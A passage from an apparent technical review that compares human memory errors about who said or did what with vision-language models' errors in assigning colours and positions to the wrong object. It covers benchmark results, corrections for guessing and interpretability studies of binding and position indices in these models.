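Thorley's explanation is that people who doubted their own memory deferred to a source they thought reliable. Participants rated the two versions of Smith as equally honest and confident, but rated the older one as less accurate, credible and competent. The two statements differed only in whether she mentioned her grandmother or her granddaughter. Thorley couldn't rule out that some people had formed a false memory of the innocent woman buying the camera. The distinction matters because someone who defers to a statement may still remember the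 event correctly, and might report it correctly if they learned that the statement was unreliable.

Other wording can have a similar effect. Thorley describes an experiment by Miller and Loftus in which people read about an argument among six students that ended in an assault, and saw a picture of each student. Half of them then answered a leading question implying that the attacker was a student in a hat, who was only a bystander. Three days later, 24 per cent of this group picked that student as the attacker, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Thorley and Rushton-Woods showed people an accident for which two men were equally responsible. When a witness statement blamed one of the men, 37 per cent of participants blamed him too, while fewer than 2 per cent blamed either man alone after a statement that didn't mention blame.

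Thorley notes that participants may have accepted the false statement more easily because the two women in the pub were of similar age and the same race. Participants could suppose they had misremembered which young woman it was. It is still unclear whether a statement could shift blame as easily from a woman to a man.

### Who said what

Research on remarks has concentrated on this kind of similarity. Taylor, Fiske and colleagues (1978) introduced the standard method in *Categorical and contextual bases of person memory and stereotyping*. They tested 207 white students in three studies to find out whether people sort others by race and sex without meaning to. If people do, listeners who forget who made a remark may still remember the speaker's race or sex, and should confuse speakers from the same group more often than speakers from different groups.

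In the first study, 21 students listened to a 15-minute discussion among six men, three Black and three white, about how to publicise a play. A photograph of each man appeared on the wall whenever he spoke, so it was clear who was talking. Each man made six suggestions. Afterwards, the students received a list of all 36 suggestions and matched each one to a photograph, guessing if they didn't know.

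The students attributed fewer than 11 suggestions correctly on average, where blind guessing would give 6. They credited about 12.4 suggestions to another man of the same race and about 13 to a man of the other race. Every suggestion had two wrong speakers of the same race and three of the other, so random mistakes would cross racial lines one and a half times as often as they stayed within them. To make the counts comparable, Taylor and colleagues multiplied the cross-race errors by two-thirds, which gave 8.67 against 12.36 within race. The difference was statistically significant, though modest. If race had had no effect, about 10 of each student's 25 errors would have stayed within race instead of 12.

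The students did not seem to do this deliberately. Only one mentioned using race to remember the speakers. Half of them had known in advance that they would have to match suggestions to speakers. They were slightly but not significantly more accurate than the others, and their pattern of errors was not significantly different.

A wrong match can arise in several ways, however. Klauer and Wegener (1998), in *Unraveling social categorization in the "Who said what?" paradigm*, built a statistical model that separates memory for the statement, for the person and for the person's category, among other processes. A much simpler version shows why this matters. Suppose a student remembers the speaker for a share *p* of the suggestions, only the speaker's race for a share *r*, and neither for a share *g*, and guesses evenly among the men who remain possible. Then

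correct = *p* + *r*/3 + *g*/6

wrong, same race = 2*r*/3 + *g*/3

wrong, other race = *g*/2

The averages from the first study put *p* at about 0.12, *r* at 0.15 and *g* at 0.72. On these assumptions, the students had no idea who had made nearly three-quarters of the suggestions, and most of their wrong answers were guesses the instructions required. For about 15 per cent of the suggestions, race narrowed the choice to three men. Few of the errors need have involved a definite but mistaken memory of someone speaking.

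The tendency extends beyond race. Taylor and colleagues also used groups of men and women, and found at least partial support for the idea that people sort speakers by sex. They also found some evidence that people distinguish the members of a subgroup better when it is small. According to Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Social Categorization and Stereotyping*, later researchers found that people spontaneously categorise others by social role and by whether they are students or teachers.

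White students did not confuse the Black speakers with each other more often than they confused the white speakers, although Taylor and colleagues had expected them to. This is surprising because white people do confuse Black faces more in face-recognition tests. A meta-analysis by Imhoff and Flade, in *Closing a Conceptual Gap in Race Perception Research*, pooled the results of many studies and found only a weak asymmetry between races in "who said what" experiments. Repetition may explain why the two methods disagree. Face-recognition tests typically show many faces briefly, while a discussion brings back the same few speakers repeatedly. In *Unpacking the boxes we put people in* (Flade, 2020), the asymmetry disappeared when people encountered the same members of each group repeatedly. Flade also found that people sorted others by group less strongly when the groups faced a common threat,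 so the same speakers may be easier or harder to confuse depending on the situation.

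## How often do models give an object its neighbour's property in still images?

In the August 2026 test by Xu and colleagues, VLMs misbound on 6 to 34 per cent of questions, although guessing could explain much of the best model's rate. A harder test, with wrong answers designed to mislead, gave rates of 9 to 36 per cent. All of this evidence comes from general-purpose models tested on pictures that researchers drew or selected, not from monitors in use.

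Earlier tests used captions. Winoground, a set of 400 examples from 2022, pairs images with captions that contain the same words in a different order, so a model cannot get the answer from the words alone. Xu and colleagues note that such tests do not show which object a wrong property came from.

### Search, counting and description

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave four VLMs the kind of search task that Treisman and Gelade had given people. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and two from OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4v. Each picture contained 4 to 50 non-target items, or distractors, and half of the pictures also contained the target. When the target was a green circle among red circles, colour alone identified it, and all four models were right every time, regardless of the number of distractors. Finding a green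 L among red Ls and green Ts requires combining colour and shape. Accuracy on this task was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew, even though the models were prompted to describe every shape before answering.

Models sometimes make mistakes when searching for an object by a single feature. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked models which quarter of a picture held the one digit whose colour differed from up to 99 others. GPT-4o was right 85 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.5 68 per cent and Llama 3.2 90B 55 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o did equally well with few digits and with many. These results are compatible with Campbell's, because the models in that study only had to say whether the odd colour was present, not where it was.

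In the counting task, Campbell and colleagues showed models 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects, which a model represents in overlapping ways. Miscounting identical objects is not misbinding, because a colour they all share cannot end up on the wrong object. It suggests a more basic difficulty in keeping objects apart.

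The description task comes closer to misbinding. The models listed the objects in scenes of 8 to 15 coloured shapes, and Campbell and colleagues predicted the number of errors from what they call feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. In their example of a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, the first two objects share a colour and the last two share a shape. A model that registers both colours and both shapes, but not how they go together, can report a yellow X, the only combination missing from the picture. It has then given the X the colour of the yellow triangle.

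Models made more errors in scenes with more triplets or more objects. This fits a later finding by Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, that one VLM's attention during search goes mainly to distractors that share a feature with the target. But Campbell and colleagues measured errors by the number of edits needed to correct the model's list. That count includes objects the model left out or invented, so the experiment indicates which scenes are risky but not how often misbinding occurs.

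### Newer models on visual search

The search results have a similar limitation, because Campbell and colleagues reported overall accuracy, which combines false reports of a green L with failures to detect one. A model that falsely reports a green L may have combined the green of a T with the shape of a red L, but missing a green L doesn't involve giving an object the wrong property.

Two later studies separated them. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) tested three lightweight Google models in August 2025 on displays of up to 256 items. When the models looked for a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares, they rarely missed it, but with 256 items and no yellow square, they reported one more than half the time. The pattern reversed in other conditions. When the target was a plain yellow cube in a three-dimensional scene that also held textured yellow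 cubes, the models missed it up to 79 per cent of the time and almost never reported one that wasn't there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models gave a default answer when a display became too complex. If so, many of the false sightings are not misbinding either, although they look like it.

Stronger models make few errors of either kind. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a red T was present among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o scored 50 per cent and o4-mini 54, no better than chance. The models almost never reported a red T that wasn't there, so GPT-4o must have answered "no" to nearly every display. The two stronger models also counted one to four Ts among up to 32 letters with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy.

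Claude Opus 4.8 did fail one of Wick's tests, wrongly reporting a tilted bar in displays of vertical bars on 49 of 100 trials. No bar in those displays was tilted, so the model invented the tilt rather than assigning one bar's tilt to another. Wick used only 25 displays for each combination of conditions, so a score of 98 per cent at one display size means one error in 50.

### InstaBind-Lite

Xu and colleagues designed InstaBind-Lite to trace wrong answers to their source. Its 524 photographs show 529 rows of three to six things of the same kind, such as cars, cups or people, with 1,773 things in total. The researchers recorded the position and colour of each one (for people, the colour of their upper clothing). They left out pictures with heavy overlap, strong reflections, tiny objects or doubtful colours. They generated 9,580 questions of four types from these records.

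| The question gives | The model must supply | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A position | A colour | What colour is the leftmost car? | 1,773 |
| A colour | A position | Where is the red car? | 1,773 |
| A neighbour's colour | A colour | What colour is the car to the right of the red car? | 2,488 |
| A position and a colour | Yes or no | Is the middle car red? | 3,546 |

If a red, a white and a blue car stand in a row and a model is asked the colour of the red one, the answers "white" and "blue" count as misbinding, but "green" does not. The misbinding rate is again a share of all questions, including those the model got right. Gemini-3.5-Flash had the lowest rate, at 5.79 per cent, or about 555 of the 9,580 questions. LLaVA-1.5 had the highest, at 34.01 per cent, or about 3,260 questions.

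All figures in the table are percentages. "Colour questions" are the 4,261 questions that ask for a colour. The column of other errors is calculated from the accuracy and misbinding rates that Xu and colleagues report for those questions.

| Model | Correct, all questions | Misbinding rate, all questions | Misbinding rate, colour questions | Other errors, colour questions | Misbindings from an adjacent object |
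|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 21.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 16.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 13.7 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 82.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 15.5 | 77.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2 | 19.0 | 21.8 | 16.0 | 80.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4 | 34.0 | 34.3 | 17.8 | 78.7 |

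The first two are commercial models, and the rest are small open ones. A few odd photographs are unlikely to explain the differences between them. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the photographs, Gemini's rate stayed between 5.0 and 6.5 per cent and LLaVA-1.5's between 32.7 and 35.2 per cent. People also checked the automatic scoring of 200 answers from the open models and agreed with it every time.

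The colour questions are the easiest to interpret. When a question asks for a position, almost any wrong answer is the position of another object in the row, so even a wrong blind guess usually counts as misbinding. A wrong yes-or-no answer doesn't name a colour, and Xu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the colours for their false statements.

On the colour questions, errors other than misbinding are about as common in the strongest models as in the weakest. Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 26 percentage points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on these questions, and 25 of those points come from less misbinding. Better models still name a colour that nothing in the group has about one time in six. Some of these errors may be differences in colour naming, such as silver for grey.

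Those other errors also make it possible to correct for guessing, as in the experiments on people. With *n* objects of different colours and *k* possible colours, the formula becomes

corrected misbinding = misbinding − (*n* − 1)/(*k* − *n*) × other errors

Most groups have three objects, so the correction factor is 2/7 if we assume ten possible colours. This lowers LLaVA-1.5's rate on the colour questions from 34 to about 29 per cent, and Gemini's from 7 to about 1. With fifteen colours, Gemini's would be between 3 and 4 per cent. The correction probably subtracts too much, because a model that misreads a colour usually picks a similar one, and Xu and colleagues chose groups whose colours are easy to tell apart. LLaVA-1.5 clearly misbinds often, but Gemini's rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 per cent.

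The scoring can also miss misbinding. If a model gives a car the colour of the wall behind it, the answer counts as an ordinary error because the wall is not in the group. The clean, well-separated photographs probably also lower the rates. Xu and colleagues tested only colour and warn that the rates may differ for actions, materials or states.

### Are neighbours really the source?

On average, about 81 per cent of the misbindings came from an object directly next to the target. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete in the model's representation of the picture. But short rows have few non-neighbours. If the question is about the middle car of three, both other cars are neighbours, so any misbinding must come from one of them.

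A row of *n* objects contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, of which *n* − 1 are adjacent. If the wrong property came from another object chosen at random, that object would be adjacent to the target with probability

(*n* − 1) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)/2] = 2/*n*

This is 67 per cent for three objects, 50 for four, 40 for five and 33 for six. InstaBind-Lite has 391 groups of three, 98 of four, 32 of five and 8 of six. To average over all 1,773 objects, multiply each group's probability by its number of objects. Each group then contributes *n* × 2/*n* = 2, whatever its size, and the average is

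2 × 529 / 1,773 ≈ 0.60

Chance would produce about 60 per cent, and the neighbour effect is the remaining 21 points. That effect is unlikely to be noise, since the lowest confidence interval among the seven models starts at 74 per cent.

The chance figure of 60 per cent is approximate because it assumes that misbindings are spread evenly over objects and question types. Questions such as "What colour is the car to the right of the red car?" ask about the inner objects in a row more often than the end ones, and inner objects have two neighbours, so the chance figure for these questions is about 66 per cent. A model that only repeats the word "red" is also counted as having taken a neighbour's colour. On the other hand, if longer rows cause more than their share of misbindings, the chance figure should be lower. Xu and colleagues report the adjacent share only for all question types together,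 so their figures do not show how large the effect is for each type.

A model can give the same wrong colour by mixing up the colours of two neighbouring cars or by miscounting and reading the second car from the left instead of the third. Xu and colleagues measured distance by order in the row, not in pixels, so they cannot say whether physical closeness matters. Cropping the picture around the target reduced misbinding in some of the open models but not in the two commercial ones, which suggests that competition from neighbours is not the whole cause.

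### Trap options

*Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of still images showing the same scene from different camera viewpoints, with questions about actions, objects, numbers and positions. One question asks what the person in a white top is doing. The right answer is pointing at flowers. Holding a watering can is a trap option, a wrong choice that is true of someone else in the scene, here a person in a black top. The third choice is "neither".

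The table shows how often six of the models chose each answer. The last two columns combine the accuracy Park and colleagues report with the share of errors in which the model chose the trap answer.

| Model | Correct | Trap | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 9% | 33% |
| InternVL3-14B | 68% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67% | 29% | 4% |
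| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 63% | 36% | 1% |

GPT-4o was the least accurate of the six models but also misbound the least, because it usually answered "neither" when it was wrong. A developer who compared only accuracy would miss this. For a monitor, answering "neither" is often the safer mistake because it avoids blaming the wrong agent.

Park and colleagues also asked four yes-or-no questions about each pair of people or objects, covering both correct pairings and both wrong ones. GPT-4o answered all four correctly for 32 per cent of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 15 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14 per cent. Random guessing would get all four right for 6 per cent. Human reviewers had removed the trivially easy questions, so the figures are for hard ones. GPT-4o also produced the descriptions used to build the test, which may have helped it.

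Models can answer some questions of this kind without seeing the picture. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) asked three open models multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the colour of another object in the picture as one of the three choices. The models answered each question once with the photograph and once with a plain grey image. They scored 56 to 83 per cent with the photograph and 34 to 56 per cent without it, where guessing would give 33. Knowing which colours are common for an object evidently helps. Rewording the prompt also raised LLaVA-1.5's score with the photograph from 56 to 73 per cent, so a model's score depends partly on how the question is worded. InstaBind-Lite has no grey-image control, although knowing common colours is less useful for working out which of three cars is red.

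Chodavarapu also checked whether models do worst on the images that lead them to invent objects, and found no sign of a link across 200 images (a correlation of about −0.05). This is weak support for treating misbinding and invention as separate problems, because each image had only a few questions and the scores covered counting and position as well as colour.

### Repeated objects and colours

Wrong answers in the tests above usually give one object a property of another, but *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) also includes wrong captions that repeat a colour or object. It has models choose the true caption for realistic generated pictures of two or three coloured objects. In its Swap test, the wrong captions exchange the colours, so that "a red cube and a blue sphere" becomes "a blue cube and a red sphere". Its Confusion test adds wrong captions such as "a red cube and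 a red sphere". Most of the models tested can only match pictures to captions, but three answer in text: Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-14B.

With two objects on a white background, these three models chose the true caption 88 to 90 per cent of the time in the Swap test and 66 to 75 per cent in the Confusion test. With three objects, they scored 82 to 90 per cent on Swap and 32 to 40 per cent on Confusion. People scored about 96 per cent on both tests. Sbrolli and colleagues conclude that repeated objects and colours expose a deeper weakness than swapped ones.

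The comparison is uneven, however, because the Confusion test has more wrong captions to reject. With two objects, it has 15 and the Swap test has one. With three objects, it has 728 and the Swap test has 5. Suppose a model rejects a swapped caption 90 per cent of the time. If each of the 15 captions were as hard to reject as the swapped one, and the model judged each independently, it would choose the true caption 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21 per cent of the time. The actual scores were more than three times as high, so the average wrong caption in the Confusion test must be easier to reject than a swapped caption.

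The caption-matching models' errors show the same pattern. With two objects, swapped colours accounted for 47 per cent of their errors in the Confusion test, although at most two of the 15 wrong captions were swaps. Repetition allows more kinds of error, but the models are still most prone to swapping two colours.

Colour questions were harder when the objects appeared in a realistic furnished scene instead of on white. The Confusion scores of the three text-answering models fell by 3 to 10 points with two objects and by 5 to 16 points with three. Sbrolli and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra objects, textures and lighting, which add colours irrelevant to the question.

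## What goes wrong inside the model?

To learn how a model comes to give one car its neighbour's colour, researchers read and change the numbers inside the model while it processes a picture. Their leading explanation is that models reuse the same codes for features such as red and square in every object, and keep objects apart mainly by position. On this account, when objects share features, the codes interfere, the model tracks positions less accurately, and it can retrieve a property from the wrong object. Experiments support each part of this explanation, but they do not show that it accounts for most misbinding. The experiments appeared between June 2025 and August 2026 and used open general-purpose models, mostly with simple coloured shapes. None examined a monitor or one of the strongest commercial models, whose internal numbers are not public.

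### Shared and joint codes

Suppose a model describes an object with four numbers, which stand for red, blue, square and circle. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). If the model describes a scene by adding up its objects, two different scenes come out the same:

red square + blue circle = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

blue square + red circle = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

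The sum contains all four features but not how they pair up.

A joint code distinguishes the two scenes by giving each combination of color and shape its own number. If the four numbers stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, the first scene is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 1, 0). A model can produce this code by multiplying each object's value for each color by its value for each shape.

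However, joint codes need many more numbers than separate codes. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 numbers if the model codes them separately and 100 if it codes them jointly. Adding ten materials raises the totals to 30 and 1,000. Joint codes also generalise badly. A red square and a red circle have no 1s in common in a joint code, so a model that has learned the word "red" from squares has to learn it again for circles. With separate codes, both objects have the same 1 for red, so the model can apply the word to any shape.

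The same overlap causes interference. To search for a red square, a model could multiply the red-square code (1, 0, 1, 0) by each object's code, number by number, and add up the results. A red square scores 2, a red circle and a blue square score 1 each, and a blue circle scores 0. If the model then adds up the scores across the scene, a red circle and a blue square together score 2, the same as one red square.

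Position can also distinguish the two scenes, but not if the model simply adds it as another feature. Suppose each object's vector gets two more numbers, for left and right. The two scenes still have the same sum, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), because each has one object on each side. The model must either keep the objects' vectors separate or use position to determine where each object's features go. For example, if the first four of eight numbers describe the left object and the last four describe the right one, a red square to the left of a blue circle is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A blue square to the left of a red circle is (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1).

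### How much pairing information do image encoders keep?

The problem is most acute in models that compress a whole picture into one vector. CLIP compresses each picture and each caption this way, then matches a picture to the caption with the most similar vector. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder but takes a separate vector for each patch of the picture. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that CLIP's vector for a picture of two objects is close to the sum of one vector per object. In one set of images, such sums accounted for 75 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on whether the estimates allowed for position.

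However, CLIP's image vectors do contain information about which features go together. Uselis and colleagues took the vectors for single objects, subtracted the parts that stood for individual features, and trained probes (small classifiers that read a particular piece of information from a model's vectors) on the rest. Accuracy at naming features fell from 94 to 5 per cent, but accuracy at identifying whole objects fell only from 96 to 85 per cent.

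Uselis and colleagues argue that CLIP mismatches pictures and captions because it learned combinations of features more or less one by one instead of learning a general rule. To test this, they trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of features, then tried them on combinations left out of training. The predicted vectors usually contained the right features, but for pictures they identified the right objects at most 20 per cent of the time. If the image and text halves of CLIP each memorised combinations in their own way, their vectors for an unfamiliar one could easily fail to match.

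A single vector can support binding, however. Uselis and colleagues trained small models of the same general design from scratch on scenes with up to two objects. In the largest experiment, with 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the share seen in training increased from 30 to 40 per cent. The researchers could reproduce what these models had learned only with formulas that multiplied feature codes as well as adding them, as in the joint code above. Most of the models read lists of symbols, but results were similar for those trained on images.

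Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much pairing information an encoder keeps. They define it as

binding information = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

Here *O* lists which combinations of features are in the picture, *Z* is the encoder's output, and *H* is uncertainty in bits. Each test picture held 18 objects that combined six colours and six shapes. Without the encoder's output, the uncertainty about *O* was 39.9 bits, or about a trillion equally likely arrangements.

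The encoder, DINOv2, produces one summary vector for the whole picture and one vector for each patch. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5 per cent) from the summary vector, which leaves more than a million possible arrangements. A probe recovered 36.8 bits (92.2 per cent) from the patch vectors, which leaves about nine. A probe that could only add up weighted entries of the summary vector recovered 14.3 per cent, almost all of it explained by knowing which colours and shapes were present. One that could multiply pairs of entries recovered 44.9 per cent.

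These percentages are minimum estimates, since a better probe might recover more. VLMs generally receive the patch vectors, so if their encoders resemble DINOv2, most of the pairing information should reach the language model. Many errors would then arise when the language model uses it. But Huang and colleagues point out that a probe may find information that the model never uses. They also found that encoders lose pairing information when objects overlap. In three-dimensional scenes, with the patch vectors averaged into one, the share fell from 59 to 45 per cent as the camera angle dropped and objects hid more of each other.

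### Interference during search

VLMs seem to use shared codes. Haputhanthri and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in four colours and four shapes, each at 81 positions, and compared the average vectors for the 16 colour-shape combinations. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than letters that shared neither. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared codes and at 0.63 with that expected from joint codes.

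This overlap could explain why the model's attention during search goes mainly to distractors that share a feature with the target. In a language model, attention determines how much each vector in the sequence draws on the others. If it works roughly like the search score above, some of the model's attention will go to a red circle when it is searching for a red square. Haputhanthri and colleagues observed this pattern but did not test whether changing the attention would remove the errors. After they trained the model to point to each object in turn, it attended much less to these distractors.

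Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, measured the overlap in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. To get a vector for red, they averaged the model's patch vectors for simple red shapes and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then checked whether the models use these vectors by replacing red with blue in every patch of a photograph:

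*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r* + (*h* · *r*) *b*

Here *h* is a patch vector, *r* and *b* are the vectors for red and blue, and *h* · *r* measures how much red the patch contains. After this edit, Qwen described a red rose as blue. Across 300 edits of photographs, the three models reported the new colour 85 to 96 per cent of the time. The vectors came from drawings in a single shade of each colour, so the results on photographs show how well a shared code generalises.

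Savietto and colleagues then asked the models whether a particular coloured shape was among 2 to 40 others, and grouped the pictures by how similar the closest distractor's vector was to the target's. As similarity rose, the models more often missed targets that were present and reported targets that were absent. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent.

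These correlations probably overstate the effect of overlap because they compare group averages, which hide variation between individual pictures. The number of shapes may also inflate them, since a picture with 40 shapes is more likely to contain a close distractor than a picture with two, and may be harder for other reasons. The edits show that the models use the colour vectors, but not that overlap between vectors causes the search errors.

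### Binding markers in text

Text poses the same problem. In "Agent A deleted Invoices and agent B opened Payroll", a language model has to connect each agent with the right action. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do language models bind entities in context?*, found that language models do this with markers they called binding IDs. According to Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, each marker is a vector that the model adds to a word's own vector, and it does not depend on the word's meaning. In the example, "A" and "deleted" would carry one marker, and "B" and "opened" another. Addition works here because the model keeps a separate vector for each word. When researchers alter the markers, the model pairs the wrong items in predictable ways, so the markers are a cause of its answers.

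Later research suggests that the markers often encode order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text in which box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries. When asked for the colour of the fruit in box B, a language model uses B's position as the second box to find the second fruit. The model forms this order information in its middle layers, at the words for the boxes and fruits, and then passes it to the last word of the question, where it produces the answer.

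### Position indices in images

Assouel and colleagues found that VLMs use an object's position in the picture in much the same way. For example, they gave models a picture of an orange triangle and a purple triangle, along with the unfinished description "There is an orange triangle and a", which the model has to complete with "purple triangle". Assouel and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages, each carried out by a group of attention heads, which are components that move information from one place in the sequence to another.

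To test the proposal, researchers ran a model on a second, slightly different picture and copied the output of particular attention heads into the run on the original picture.

| Stage | What the heads do | Second picture | Where the output goes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve an index | Find the position of the object already mentioned | The triangles change places | The words "orange triangle" | Orange |
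| Select an index | Choose the position of the object still to be described | The triangles change places | The last word | Orange |
| Retrieve features | Get the colour and shape at that position | The purple triangle is pink | The last word | Pink |

The first row is the most informative. The words "orange triangle" describe the same object in both pictures, so copying the heads' output would change nothing if they passed on its colour and shape. If they passed on its position, the model would treat the purple triangle's position as already described and output "orange" again. Assouel and colleagues found heads at each stage that shifted the answer in the predicted direction. In Qwen2-VL, these were mainly in layers 12 to 16, 18 to 19 and 20 to 27 for the three stages respectively. Six other open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families gave similar results.

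The researchers also edited the indices directly. Using realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals, they estimated an average index for each position, left and right, then subtracted one from the heads' output and added the other. All seven models then named the other animal's colour more than 79 per cent of the time at every stage. These are the best results from a range of edit strengths and numbers of heads, so a fixed setting would probably do worse. Indices taken from the description task also improved five models' answers to questions about which object was above, below or beside another, which suggests that the models use the same indices for different tasks.

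### Do faulty indices cause the errors?

To connect the indices to errors, Assouel and colleagues compared pictures in which every object had its own colour and shape with pictures in which objects shared features, such as nine objects made from three colours and three shapes. When objects shared features, the models' indices matched the true positions less well and accuracy fell sharply. The researchers then took average indices from successful trials with distinct objects and inserted them into trials with shared features. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

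| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, index inserted | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 29% |

The improvement shows that faulty indices cause some of the errors. But half or more of the gap remained, even though the inserted index was the correct one for the missing object and so in effect told the model where to look. Either the models also fail at another stage, or an average index is a poor substitute for a real one. In an earlier version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) replaced Qwen2-VL-7B's whole internal state at the last word in one layer. This raised the score from 89 to 94 per cent with nine objects and from 59 to 70 with sixteen, closing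 about half the gap to the 99 and 79 per cent reached with distinct objects. They said it was still unclear why shared features degrade the indices.

These errors also may not be misbinding. The pictures with shared features contained every combination of their colours and shapes, so any wrong answer built from those features described another object in the picture, usually one the prompt had already mentioned. The model may have lost track of which objects were on the list without matching a colour to the wrong shape.

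### Where does the position information come from?

Cui and colleagues traced position information in five open VLMs from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. Their pictures showed three items in a row or column, and the models had to name, for example, the colour of the square to the left of another. Probes could recover each item's place in the order from the encoder's output, both in the patches that showed the items and in strips of background patches that lined up with the nearest item.

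The background affected the model's answers. Cui and colleagues replaced the vectors for the left and right squares with vectors from another picture, chosen to keep the colours the same and change only the position information. When they replaced only the vectors for the patches that showed the squares, the answer usually stayed the same. When they also replaced those for the strips of background, the model named the square on the wrong side.

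The language model can also work out the order by itself. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position information by replacing each square with one of the same colour from the middle of an otherwise empty picture, and the background with a blank one. Accuracy dropped but stayed above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The language model had formed order information in its middle layers, this time in the patches that showed the squares. Cui and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main source of order information and the language model is a backup.

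This is hard to reconcile with a result from Assouel and colleagues, who swapped indices by editing only the patches that showed the objects. The models then reported the other object's colour. Both groups tested Qwen2-VL-7B, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference. The methods might explain it, because Assouel and colleagues changed only the part of each patch vector that attention uses to find a match, and they named a shape in their question instead of a direction.

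Strengthening the encoder's position information can correct a model's errors about ordinary photographs. Cui and colleagues asked models which of two objects was on the left or above, and edited every patch vector by adding the directions their probes had learned. Accuracy rose from 53 to 72 per cent in Gemma-3-4b and from 60 to 82 per cent in Qwen2-VL-2B. The edit corrected 40 and 54 per cent of the two models' errors, compared with 10 and 13 per cent for random directions. They chose the strength of the edit separately for each question, which inflates these figures, but they report that the gains persisted when they used other questions to set the strength in advance. The errors concerned where objects were, not which colour or action belonged to which object, so the method might help less with misbinding.

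### Weak or misleading visual signals

A model can also name the wrong colour or material because it has misread the object itself, without interference from other objects. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) defend this kind of explanation in *When Visual Signals Mislead*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B yes-or-no questions, such as whether a jacket was leather. The right answer was no for all 3,597 questions they analysed for each model.

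They mainly tested the idea that models say yes out of habit, because the words in the question often go together. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" with the photograph and with a plain grey image. The preference with the photograph correlated with wrong answers at 0.76 to 0.84, and the preference with the grey image at only 0.07 to 0.18. The low correlation for the grey image is good evidence that habit explains few of the individual errors. The high correlation for the photograph reveals little about the cause, because the model answers "yes" exactly when it favours "yes" with the photograph. That correlation would be just as high if the model were responding to a leather bag next to the jacket.

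Zhang and colleagues distinguish two problems. For colours and for states such as open or closed, they argue that the visual signal usually favours the correct answer but is too weak. Making the threshold for "yes" stricter cut false reports of colour by 12 to 17 percentage points, although it also makes models miss more colours that are there. For some materials, such as rubber and leather, the signal is wrong by the time the model answers. The same adjustment did nothing for materials in two of the three models.

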